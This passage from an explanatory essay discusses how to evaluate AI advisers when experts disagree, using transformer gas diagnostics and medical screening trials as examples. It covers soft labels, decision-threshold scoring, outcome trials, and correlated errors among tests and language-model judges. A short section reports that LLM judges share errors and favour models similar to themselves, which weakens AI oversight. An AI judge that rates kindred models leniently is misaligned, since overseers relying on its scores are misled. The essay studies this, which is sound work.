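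The allowance, ε, lets an AI do somewhat worse than the experts and still pass, because AI labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues set it to 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd-workers, so it is largest where human labels are most expensive. A utility mainly concerned about missing an arc could set ε to zero.

They tried the test on ten datasets with six language models that are now old. On images of skin lesions, which six skilled annotators scored for signs of melanoma, Gemini-1.5-Pro beat all six annotators and GPT-4o beat none. No model passed on a dataset in which three experts compared chatbot conversations.

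The result depends heavily on the experts. If they are inconsistent, an AI may fail because the remaining experts don't provide a consistent standard. But Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could also deliberately choose weak annotators to help an AI pass, and they recommend always reporting how well the annotators agree.

The test also needs each expert's own answers, which many datasets do not preserve. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 318 cases that three dermatologists had all judged clear enough to assess. The researchers had to reconstruct which doctor had made each diagnosis, and could do so for only 78 cases. The doctors had been less confident about these 78 than about the other 240, so the 78 were not fully typical of the original set.

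### Carrying uncertain labels into accuracy

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two reasons for disagreement. Annotators may make mistakes, which more or better annotators could reduce, or the image may not contain enough information to decide. Annotator mistakes also make a soft label based on a few votes uncertain, since another panel might have voted differently.

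This method replaces the single soft label with many plausible ones. A statistical model generates them from the experts' answers, and they vary more if the evaluator assumes the experts are less reliable. For each label, the evaluator takes the diagnosis with the most weight and checks whether the AI included it. The uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is the average result over all labels and cases.

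In one of their cases, six dermatologists listed possible diagnoses for a skin lesion in order of likelihood. The usual rule gives a diagnosis one point for first place, half a point for second and a third for third. If tied diagnoses each get the full points for their place, haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, scores 3.5 and melanoma, a dangerous cancer, scores 3.3. Two AIs each listed three diagnoses that included haemangioma, so both would be marked right if that were the only correct answer. But only one also listed melanoma. Its adjusted accuracy was 99% or 100%, depending on the statistical model, and the other AI's was 52% or 70%.

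The leading diagnosis was substantially uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases in the dataset. One AI's overall accuracy differed by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable sets of plausible labels. Requiring the AIs to match the two or three leading diagnoses instead of one changed their ranking.

The evaluator has to choose the reliability setting, and settings that placed more trust in the experts generally gave higher measured accuracy. Stutz and colleagues therefore report results for a range of settings. They also assume that the experts' answers are independent once the plausible labels are fixed, and caution that the model might not produce the correct probabilities even with an unlimited number of experts.

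Evaluators can also hide disagreement by asking each expert for only one diagnosis. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study language models that rate the output of other AI systems. They call a rating task indeterminate if more than one rating can be correct, and recommend that evaluators consider asking raters for every reasonable answer instead of forcing them to choose one.

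For example, imagine two panels of engineers asked to choose between D1 and D2:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consider only D1 reasonable | 55% | 40% |
| Consider only D2 reasonable | 45% | 0% |
| Consider both reasonable | 0% | 60% |
| Choose D1 when forced | 55% | 55% |

The last row assumes that a quarter of the undecided engineers on panel 2 choose D1 and the rest choose D2, perhaps to be safe. Both panels then produce the same soft label, but nobody on panel 2 would call D1 wrong. An AI that rates both answers as reasonable but tends to choose D1 when forced to pick one would also seem to disagree with the undecided engineers, even though they rate both as reasonable too. The D1 and D2 rows in the IEC standard overlap, so the standard already allows a case to fit both.

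Guerdan and colleagues tested five commercial language models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. The judge chosen with the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen with a method that accounted for multiple reasonable ratings. To apply their correction, evaluators need to know how raters choose when forced to pick one rating, so they have to collect some responses in which raters list every rating they find reasonable.

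### Reporting results by level of certainty

Even a careful score may not distinguish good advice from bad when experts are nearly evenly split. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain this with a biased coin in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*. If 60% of experts choose the majority answer to a yes-or-no question, another expert from the same population should match it about 60% of the time, and someone who guesses will match it about 50% of the time. On 100 such cases, the expert has only about one chance in 60,000 of scoring 80% or more. If 90% choose the majority answer, the expert will almost certainly reach 80%, while the guesser will still score about 50%.

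They tested this on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists supplied the answer key, and three others and several AI models read the same images. The table shows accuracy for two findings, grouped by how the five had voted:

| Vote | Medical devices: radiologists | Medical devices: Gemini 3 | Enlarged heart: radiologists | Enlarged heart: Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 67% | 62% | 66% | 63% |
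| 4 to 1 | 90% | 77% | 79% | 72% |
| 5 to 0 | 98% | 72% | 98% | 91% |

For medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, a gap of five points on the disputed images grew to 26 points on the unanimous ones. The older Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on the most disputed images but worse on the unanimous ones.

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever even experts score poorly overall. Each group's results should also include its size, the number of expert answers per case and the share of positive cases. The share of positive cases matters for interpreting their own F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. Gemini 3 seems to do half as well as the radiologists on unanimous images of the heart (0.35 against 0.70), but only six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart.

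The levels are also approximate, because equally uncertain samples can end up in different groups. If every expert had an 80% chance of choosing D1 over D2 for a certain kind of sample, five experts would be unanimous about a third of the time and split three to two about a quarter of the time.

Elangovan and colleagues argue that soft labels have the same problem, although their proof covers only scores against a majority label. A soft label can distinguish a 50% forecast from a confident guess, but it cannot distinguish an expert who has weighed the evidence and concluded that the chances are even from a novice who says 50% because they have no idea. To tell these two apart, the evaluator needs other cases, in which the expert would be confident and right. Reporting only the clear cases would not be enough, because operators need advice most when the methods conflict.

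### Are five old rules a sample of informed opinion?

Critics can accept this for panels of doctors and still reject it for the transformer methods. A doctor's vote is at least an informed opinion about the patient, but the five methods are old rules that became standard for historical reasons, and nobody chose them as a fair sample of what engineers now believe. So if three of the five give D1, it doesn't follow that D1 is 60% likely.

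The weights are arbitrary because they depend on which version of each method is used. With equal weighting, replacing the simple key gas rule with the IEEE profiles lowers PD from 25% to zero in the loose-bolts label. Replacing the current Rogers limits with the older codes adds a vote for low-energy discharge and raises D1 from 62.5% to 70%. Neither change adds evidence about the transformer. Rogers and the IEC method also use the same three ratios, so counting both gives those ratios extra influence.

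Defenders can reply that a single label chosen by majority vote has the same problem, because it depends on the same arbitrary selection of methods and then treats the winning answer as 100% certain. This shows that voting is no better, but it does not justify treating the spread of answers as a probability.

A more constructive reply is to ask engineers for the probabilities. They could see all the methods' results along with the electrical tests and the transformer's history, and discount a rule they know is poor at detecting a particular fault. Their probabilities would still need checking, because a whole panel can be overconfident.

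The evaluator could also take the weights from inspections. Suppose utilities had opened 20 transformers with the same pattern of answers as the loose-bolts case and found D1 in 17 and D2 in three. The label would be 85% D1 and 15% D2, and the certain AI would win with a score of 0.045 against the cautious AI's 0.185. But with only 20 transformers, the true share of D1 could plausibly be as low as 64%, in which case the cautious AI would win. The IEC database has only 25 cases of D1, so most patterns of answers would have far fewer than 20 examples.

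Without such data, an evaluator can calculate the score under several reasonable weightings and claim that one AI is better only if it scores better under all of them. By that standard, the loose-bolts case does not show that either AI is better. Results from a large set of transformers might, if one AI scored better under every weighting.

Even with better weights, the score would not reflect the consequences of a wrong diagnosis. If the true fault is a powerful arc, an AI that assigns 100% probability to partial discharge gets the same Brier score, 2, as one that assigns 100% to low-energy discharge. But an operator is more likely to leave the transformer running after the first diagnosis.

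## The fifth view: judge the advice by the decision it leads to

People who hold the fifth view want to score advice by what the operator does with it and penalize a wrong diagnosis according to the harm it causes. After a worrying gas report, the operator can take another sample, reduce the load, switch the transformer off for inspection or replace it. If two diagnoses lead to the same choice, the evaluator doesn't need to know which one is right.

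### Which disagreements change the action

Under one set of rules, the methods' disagreement about T-18 makes almost no difference to what the operator should do. Facility Results' *IEEE Dissolved Gas Analysis Guidelines* (2019) summarises the action table from the IEEE's 1991 guide, which newer editions have replaced. The table puts a transformer in one of four conditions, based on whichever gas has the worst level. Ethylene above 200 ppm means Condition 4, and T-18 had 282 ppm. The operator should then plan an outage, call the manufacturer and take oil samples every week, or every day if combustible gas is rising by 10 ppm a day or more. If it is rising by more than 30 ppm a day, the operator should consider taking the transformer out of service.

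None of these steps requires a fault type. A second oil sample would help T-18's operator more than an eighth interpretation method. The main exception is when acetylene keeps rising. Facility Results then advises switching the transformer off, because it probably has an active arc.

Other rules make more use of the diagnosis. In *New frontiers of DGA interpretation for power transformers and their accessories*, Duval considers high-energy arcs the most dangerous faults, along with sparks and hot spots above 300 °C in paper. Sparks and hot spots in oil are less dangerous, and partial discharge is usually harmless. *Advances in DGA interpretation*, a later CIGRE brochure by Duval, Bocsi and colleagues, also separates hot spots in oil from the more serious faults in paper.

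On this ranking, the location of a fault can matter more than its code. For low-energy discharges (D1), Duval suggests that inspection and repair may be necessary above 120 ppm of acetylene if the fault is in paper, but only above 430 ppm if it is in oil. The transformer with the loose bolts had 200 ppm. The IEC ratios and the Duval triangle both classify its fault as D1, but neither shows whether the discharge was in paper or oil.

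| Action | Disagreement that could change it |
|---|---|
| Sample again sooner | whether the gas levels are abnormal or rising |
| Reduce the load | overheating or discharge, since overheating often eases at lower load |
| Plan an outage and inspect | fault in paper or in oil |
| Switch off at once | active arc or something milder |
| Replace | whether a crew can repair the damage |

### When an inspection is worth its cost

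Suppose an outage for inspection costs 1 and an undetected fault costs 40. These figures are assumed, and the 40 is an average over faults that destroy the transformer and faults that never cause trouble. If p is the probability of a fault, then:

expected cost of inspecting = 1

expected cost of leaving the unit in service = 40p

Inspecting is cheaper when 40p is greater than 1, so the operator should inspect whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 1/40, or 2.5%. If repairing a fault after an inspection costs another 10, the cost of inspecting becomes 1 + 10p and the threshold rises to 1/30, or 3.3%.

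An error in the AI's probability matters only if it puts the reported figure on the wrong side of the threshold. If the AI reports 30% when the true figure is 90%, the decision is the same as it would be with the true figure, because both are above the threshold. Reporting 1% when the true figure is 4% is a much smaller error, but it leads to the wrong decision because the threshold lies between the two.

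The same reasoning applies to the two AIs that assessed the loose bolts in the previous section. One gave 100% to D1, and the other gave 50% to D1, 30% to a high-energy discharge (D2) and 20% to partial discharge (PD). Assume that leaving the fault for a year causes average damage of 2 for PD, 20 for D1 and 80 for D2, and that leaving it for a month causes 0, 1 and 10. A planned outage in a month costs 1 plus that month's damage, and switching off today costs 4.

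| Action | Expected cost, certain AI | Expected cost, cautious AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leave for a year | 20 | 34.4 |
| Planned outage in a month | 2 | 4.5 |
| Switch off today | 4 | 4 |

Both AIs' forecasts support switching the transformer off. They differ only on whether the outage can wait a month, and they would agree on that too if switching off today cost 5 instead of 4.

### Two advisers with the same accuracy

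Suppose a fleet has 1,000 transformers, 50 of them faulty, with the original costs of 1 and 40. The operator inspects every unit the adviser flags.

| | Faults found | Faults missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 45 | 5 | 95 | 90% | 340 |
| Adviser B | 30 | 20 | 80 | 90% | 910 |
| Inspect nothing | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% | 2,000 |
| Inspect everything | 50 | 0 | 950 | 5% | 1,000 |

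Following adviser A costs 140 for inspections and 5 × 40 = 200 for missed faults, a total of 340. Adviser B is just as accurate, but following it costs nearly three times as much. Inspecting nothing has the highest accuracy and the highest cost.

Medical statisticians often use a measure called net benefit, which puts the same comparison in terms of cases found. With t as the action threshold:

net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

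Here t is 1/40, so t/(1 − t) is 1/39. Finding a fault saves 39, which is the 40 it would have cost minus 1 for the inspection, and a false alarm wastes 1. Per 1,000 transformers, the net benefit is 42.6 for Adviser A, 27.9 for Adviser B, 25.6 for inspecting everything and zero for inspecting nothing. Following Adviser A is therefore worth as much as finding 42.6 faults with no false alarms.

Net benefit weighs errors properly, but an evaluator still needs an answer key to count them, and if the key is wrong about which units are faulty, the net benefit is wrong too. To avoid using a key, the evaluator has to compare outcomes between operators who get the advice and operators who don't.

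### An outcome trial in breast screening

Medical researchers have run such comparisons. Radiologists often disagree about whether a mammogram looks suspicious, but researchers in the Swedish MASAI trial didn't have to settle those disagreements because they counted the cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed later.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

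The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last round. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis that Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
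| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, which Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced as "fewer missed cancer cases", but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading was at most 20% worse on this measure, and they succeeded, because the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20.

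The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found by screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, or 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) in the AI group. It rises whenever screening finds more cancers, including any that would never have harmed the patient. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. The other extra detections may have prevented harm after the two years, or they may have led to unnecessary treatment. Sánchez notes that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

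MASAI tested the AI and the radiologists together, which is more useful to a hospital than a test of the AI alone, because accurate advice does not always improve decisions. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written medical cases. Doctors scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it.

### How many transformers a trial would need

MASAI recorded only 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women, and transformer failures are also rare. The CIGRE survey of units operating at 100 kilovolts and above implies a failure rate of about 0.28% a year, less than half the rate in CIGRE's previous survey. *Lessons Learned from Analysis of Power Transformer Failure Rates* (Hernandez, Hancock and Salmeron, 2022) reports yearly rates between 0.32% and 0.56% from 2015 to 2021, based on data from 40 utilities in North and South America with more than 50,000 transformers.

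Suppose that half of the transformers follow the AI's advice and the other half follow current practice. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each half needs approximately:

unit-years = 7.85 × (r₁ + r₂)/(r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the yearly failure rates. With a rate of 0.3% under current practice, the totals for both halves are:

| Failures the AI prevents | Unit-years needed | Time with 1,000 transformers | Time with 50,000 transformers |
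|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31,400 | 31 years | 8 months |
| 25% | 146,500 | 147 years | 3 years |
| 10% | 994,000 | 994 years | 20 years |

At a failure rate of 0.56%, the trial would need roughly half as many. But it would need more if utilities assigned whole substations to one group or the other, since transformers at the same site share weather and maintenance crews.

Preventing even 25% of failures may be optimistic, because an AI that reads gas levels can only help when those levels become abnormal before the failure. Vandalism or cooling loss caused some of the failures in Hernandez and colleagues' data. Hosseini cites an estimate that about 10% of failure-related events happen while gas levels are still typical. *Power Transformer Health Assessment Derived From Low Energy and Dissolved Parameters* (Moodley, 2012) describes a transformer at a South African hydroelectric station that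 failed in 2001 although routine tests had given no warning.

### When the decision changes the outcome

A repair can prevent the failure that would have proved a warning correct. Randomly assigning which group receives the AI's advice solves much of this problem, because the evaluator no longer has to judge each warning. If the advice prevents failures, the group that receives it will have fewer than the group that doesn't.

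The evaluator still has to decide what counts as a failure. In the database that Hernandez and colleagues use, the answer can depend on the owner's decision about the same gassing transformer:

| Owner's decision | Entry in the database |
|---|---|
| Remove the gas from the oil and return the unit to service | still in service |
| Judge the unit unsafe to keep in service | failure |
| Judge the unit too old to be worth investigating | retirement |

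If owners recorded removals as failures, an AI that persuaded them to remove dangerous transformers would raise the recorded failure rate, even if every removal prevented a fire. If they recorded the same removals as retirements, the AI would appear to prevent failures even when the transformers were sound. A trial should therefore record forced outages, planned removals and repairs separately, and compare their total cost.

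Preventive action also distorts the historical records a utility might use for comparison. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF found that its transformer health model gave higher failure rates than past records show. SINTEF attributes part of the gap to owners replacing worn transformers before they could fail.

### Whose costs count

People can also disagree about the costs. On 20 March 2025, a transformer caught fire at the North Hyde substation in west London. The fire cut power to 71,655 customers, and Heathrow Airport closed. According to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, Great Britain's electricity system operator, the fire most likely began when moisture got into a bushing, an insulated connection that carries current into the tank. Oil samples from 2018 had shown high moisture in one of the transformer's bushings. Under the owner's guidance, such a reading meant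 a fault was imminent and the bushing needed replacing, but nobody replaced it.

The Independent reported more than 1,400 cancelled flights and an estimate that airlines lost up to £100 million. An owner who considered only the cost of a new transformer would miss those losses. The network companies told NESO that they hadn't known how badly the loss of one supply point could affect the airport, so they could not have estimated the full cost beforehand.

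Suppose an undetected fault costs the owner 40 and other people 360. The threshold for inspection then falls from 1/40 to 1/400. In the fleet of 1,000, inspecting everything would still cost 1,000, but following Adviser A would cost 140 + 5 × 400 = 2,140.

The evaluator does not always need to settle such disputes. Following Adviser A costs less than following Adviser B whenever an undetected fault costs more than two inspections. It also costs less than inspecting the whole fleet or inspecting nothing when an undetected fault costs between about 3 and 172 inspections. People who put that cost at 10, 40 or 150 inspections would therefore all choose Adviser A, and only those who put it above about 172 would inspect the whole fleet.

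North Hyde also shows that an outcome depends on more than the quality of the advice. The 2018 reading was a valid warning, but a trial that counted only failures would count the fire against whoever gave that warning.

### Getting an answer sooner

Researchers can shorten a trial by using a surrogate outcome, an earlier result that stands in for the one that matters. *ScreenTrustMRI*, a trial of AI in breast screening, includes both. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes how the researchers invited women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, then randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to an MRI scan or no scan. They planned to report the cancers found by MRI first, then the main outcome, advanced cancer within 27 months. A utility could likewise first report how many inspections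 found damage worth repairing, then count forced outages over the following years.

Surrogates can mislead if the AI mainly finds minor problems. In a colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. The gain was mostly in small growths, and the trial did not measure whether fewer patients developed cancer. Similarly, an AI that found many harmless sparks in transformers would do well if judged by the number of faults it found.

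Past failures can provide some evidence without a trial. EPRI's *Transmission Asset Management Analytics (P34)* reports that, on a large US utility's fleet, a combination of AI and expert rules predicted failures better and raised fewer false alarms than either alone. The summary gives no error rates. Draper and Dukarm, in *Advancements in Dissolved Gas Analysis*, point out that engineers set the usual gas limits by looking for unusual readings, without connecting them to failures. They recommend survival analysis, which would relate each transformer's last gas sample to whether and when the transformer failed. This could supply the probability an operator needs for the inspection threshold, although past maintenance would still have prevented some failures.

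Utilities could also introduce the AI in stages. At first it would run silently, so that engineers could compare its advice with current practice without acting on it. Substations would then start using it in random order, and those still waiting would serve as the comparison group. Sánchez mentions a stroke-care trial with this "stepped-wedge" design.

A more efficient trial would randomise only the transformers for which the AI and current practice recommend different actions, since the others would get the same treatment either way. Suppose the AI recommends inspecting 5% of units that current practice would leave alone, and 3% of these units fail each year without an inspection. They would account for half of all failures at the overall rate of 0.3%. If inspection halved their failure rate, it would prevent 25% of all failures. The trial would need about 3,140 unit-years from this group,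 or 62,800 unit-years across the whole fleet, compared with 146,500 for the ordinary design. The units left uninspected would be treated as they are now. Testing the opposite disagreement would be harder, because someone would have to leave a transformer running when current practice called for an inspection.

Even 62,800 unit-years is too many for most utilities, but a pooled fleet the size of the one Hernandez and colleagues studied could supply them in about 15 months. Pooling also reduces the influence of chance. One small fleet in their data had a failure rate of 4.55% in 2016, the rate that one failure among 22 transformers would produce. The participating utilities would have to agree on what counts as a failure, use the same version of the AI and randomly choose which disputed transformers to inspect.

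## Do the methods, the experts and the AI make the same mistakes?

A second diagnosis that agrees with the first is strong evidence only if the two were unlikely to make the same mistake. In the three-method example used for latent class models, where 30% of transformers are faulty, a unit that method A flags has a 79% chance of being faulty. If method B also flags it, the chance rises to 97% if the two methods err independently, but stays at 79% if B copies A. Expert panels, latent class models and soft labels all use agreement as evidence, so their results depend on how close the errors are to being independent.

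### Conditional independence

Two raters A and B are conditionally independent if, for every true state d and every pair of answers a and b:

P(A = a and B = b | d) = P(A = a | d) × P(B = b | d)

With more raters, the probability of the whole set of answers must equal the product of the separate probabilities. Accurate raters can agree on nearly every unit and still meet this condition, because the true state explains their agreement. They break it if they are wrong together more often than their separate error rates predict. For yes-or-no answers, the size of the departure among faulty units is a covariance:

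P(both report a fault | faulty) − Se(A) × Se(B)

Sound units have their own covariance, with false-alarm rates in place of the sensitivities.

The gas methods probably fail this condition. Pepe and Janes give the example of tests for one substance in a biological sample, where the amount of the substance affects every result. The gas methods likewise use the same few gases from one oil sample, so if the laboratory mixes up two bottles, they all diagnose the wrong transformer. The Doernenburg, Rogers and IEC rules also share ratios. Experts learn these rules and read the same laboratory report. An AI trained on one method's diagnoses learns that method's errors too.

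Even physically unrelated tests can miss the same faults. Suppose that half of all faults are weak, and that a gas method and an acoustic sensor each detect 95% of strong faults and 65% of weak ones. Each misses 20% of faults overall, so if their errors were independent, they would both miss the same 4% of faults. Instead, they both miss the same 6.25%, because weak faults are hard for both to detect.

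### Shared errors in the three-method example

Suppose methods A and B keep their error rates, but their errors now have a covariance of 0.03 among both faulty and sound units. Method C shares no errors with either. In a fleet of 1,000 units, A and B are wrong together on 43 instead of 13.

The evaluator sees only that the overall covariance of A and B has risen from 0.1176 to 0.1476. With prevalence held at 0.3, the same steps as before give:

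J(A)² = 0.1476 × 0.1008 / (0.0882 × 0.21) = 0.803, so J(A) = 0.90

J(C)² = 0.1008 × 0.0882 / (0.1476 × 0.21) = 0.287, so J(C) = 0.54

The true values of J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) are 0.80 and 0.60. The formula counts all the agreement between A and B as accuracy, so A looks better than it is. C looks worse than it is because it agrees with A and B less than they agree with each other.

If the evaluator also estimates prevalence from the data, the errors change only slightly:

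| | Prevalence | A: sensitivity / specificity | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, with shared errors | 30% | 90% / 90% | 80% / 90% | 70% / 90% |
| Independence assumed, prevalence held | 30% | 97% / 93% | 86% / 93% | 65% / 88% |
| Independence assumed, prevalence estimated | 32% | 94% / 94% | 84% / 94% | 64% / 89% |

The first and last rows predict exactly the same number of units for each of the eight combinations of answers, so no amount of data from these three methods could show which row is right.

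The estimates are most misleading when the method that doesn't share the others' errors is the best of the three. Suppose two gas methods each have a J of 0.70 and an acoustic sensor has a J of 0.80. If the gas methods share errors to the same extent and prevalence is again held at 0.3, the estimates are reversed, at 0.80 for the gas methods and 0.70 for the sensor. An AI that found faults the gas methods miss could be underrated in the same way.

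### Evidence from medical tests

Pepe and Janes had data on 666 people who had three hearing tests and a gold-standard assessment, so they could compare a latent class model's estimates with the truth. The accuracy estimates in the last column are approximate and calculated from the frequencies they published.

| | Actual | Model assuming independence |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of impairment | 42% | 54% |
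| Sensitivity of the three tests | 66%, 63%, 75% | 84%, 76%, 90% |
| Specificity of the three tests | 60%, 64%, 46% | 87%, 87%, 69% |

The model gave anyone with two or more positive results at least a 78% chance of being impaired. Diagnosing an impairment in all of these people would have wrongly labelled 42% of the people with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with an impairment.

With four or more tests, analysts can add terms for shared errors to the model, but they have to decide which tests share errors. With four tests, the basic model leaves only six degrees of freedom, too few to estimate all 12 possible covariances. Each of the six pairs of tests has two covariances, one among faulty units and one among sound units.

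The data may not help much with this choice. Albert and Dodd (2004) showed in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, models with different forms of dependence may fit the data about equally well. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on tests for the worm infection schistosomiasis, reports that the forms are typically very hard to tell apart with ten tests or fewer, and that using ten is unrealistic in most cases.

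The usual checks for shared errors can also flag the wrong tests. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated 504,000 datasets with four tests, in which only tests 1 and 2 shared errors. They fitted a model that assumed no tests shared errors, then looked for pairs of tests whose agreement it failed to explain. The most common check, a plot of the unexplained correlations, identified tests 1 and 2 in only 12% of datasets and wrongly flagged tests 3 and 4 in 65%.

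This probably happens because the model has already counted the agreement between tests 1 and 2 as accuracy, which leaves the genuine agreement between tests 3 and 4 unexplained. An engineer relying on such a plot might conclude that the acoustic and electrical tests shared errors and the gas methods did not. In the simulations, the model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by about nine percentage points, and in some datasets by as much as 40.

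Knowledge of how the tests work is a better guide. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, analysed stool samples from 623 patients for campylobacter, a common cause of bacterial gut infection. Each sample had five tests: a laboratory culture, a DNA test and three tests for the bacterium's antigens. The researchers suspected that the antigen tests would share errors, and compared three models:

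| Model | All five negative (522 observed) | All five positive (41 observed) | Result of overall fit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared errors | 519.6 | 34.2 | poor fit |
| Errors shared by all five tests | 521.2 | 42.4 | poor fit |
| Errors shared by the antigen tests | 522.1 | 40.2 | acceptable, narrowly |

In the third model, the estimated prevalence of infection was 10.5% (95% interval 8.4% to 13.3%), compared with 9.0% by culture alone. Culture, the usual reference standard, found an estimated 82.1% of infections (70.2% to 90.1%). The two best antigen tests had sensitivities of 98.5% and 97.2% and specificities of 97.9% and 99.1%. If culture had been treated as always right, the share of their positive results counted as correct would have been 12 to 18 percentage points too low.

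These estimates are plausible, since the bacteria are fragile and can die before they grow in culture. The estimates also changed little when each antigen test was left out in turn. But only 60 patients had mixed results, so the data provide little information about which tests err together. Two pairs of tests still agreed more or less often than the third model predicted.

Assuming that tests make errors independently may be reasonable in some cases. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence of correlated errors among tests for a genetic variant. Unlike a transformer fault, a genetic variant has no mild form that every test would tend to miss. However, the paper tests for correlated errors by comparing how well models fit, and Albert and Dodd found such comparisons unreliable when there are few tests.

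### Different language models, similar mistakes

An evaluator who has too few engineers for a panel might ask several language models to judge an AI's diagnoses. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that even models from different companies share many errors, so their opinions are not fully independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they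 both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated a connection between the two.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures how similar two models are with a version of kappa in which the expected agreement depends on the models' accuracy. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each option. Among 130 models, the more capable a model was, the more similar it was to models of comparable accuracy from other developers.

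Part of this trend could come from errors in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. Suppose 3% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, and the judges each score 92% but make their other errors independently. The wrong answers in the key would alone produce a correlation of about 0.3 between the judges' apparent errors.

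Shared errors distort scores when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues used one model at a time as the answer key and found that each overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their right answers wrong when its own were mistaken. The imitator and the better adviser in the first section illustrate the same problem.

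Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a small model from its own family 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). All nine judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. They note that these correlations do not establish the cause.

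### How many judges is a panel worth?

A formula from survey statistics converts a panel of n judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With each answer coded 1 if wrong and 0 if right, the average correlation between two judges' errors (r) was 0.39. The panel is therefore worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges.

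The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The Dawid–Skene model and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11% of that gap, even when Kohli supplied the correct answers. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

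"Correct" here means the majority answer of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed. Some of the errors that the panel's models share may therefore be defensible readings. But the panel also did worse than its best member on two other sets of questions, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Newer models are more accurate but not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses. These are the results for 400 pairs of responses:

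| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models plus the five open-weight ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three frontier models come from different companies, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models raised the effective number, which measures how much independent information the votes contain, but did not make the vote more accurate than that of the three alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate than the three (71.3% against 68.0%). The effective number therefore does not predict which panel will be right most often.

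Treating every vote as independent can also make a difference between two AI systems look statistically significant when it is not. In one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, ten judges each assessed 100 pairs of responses. Counting all 1,000 votes separately gave a significant result in 79% of repeated samples, compared with 52% when counting each pair once.

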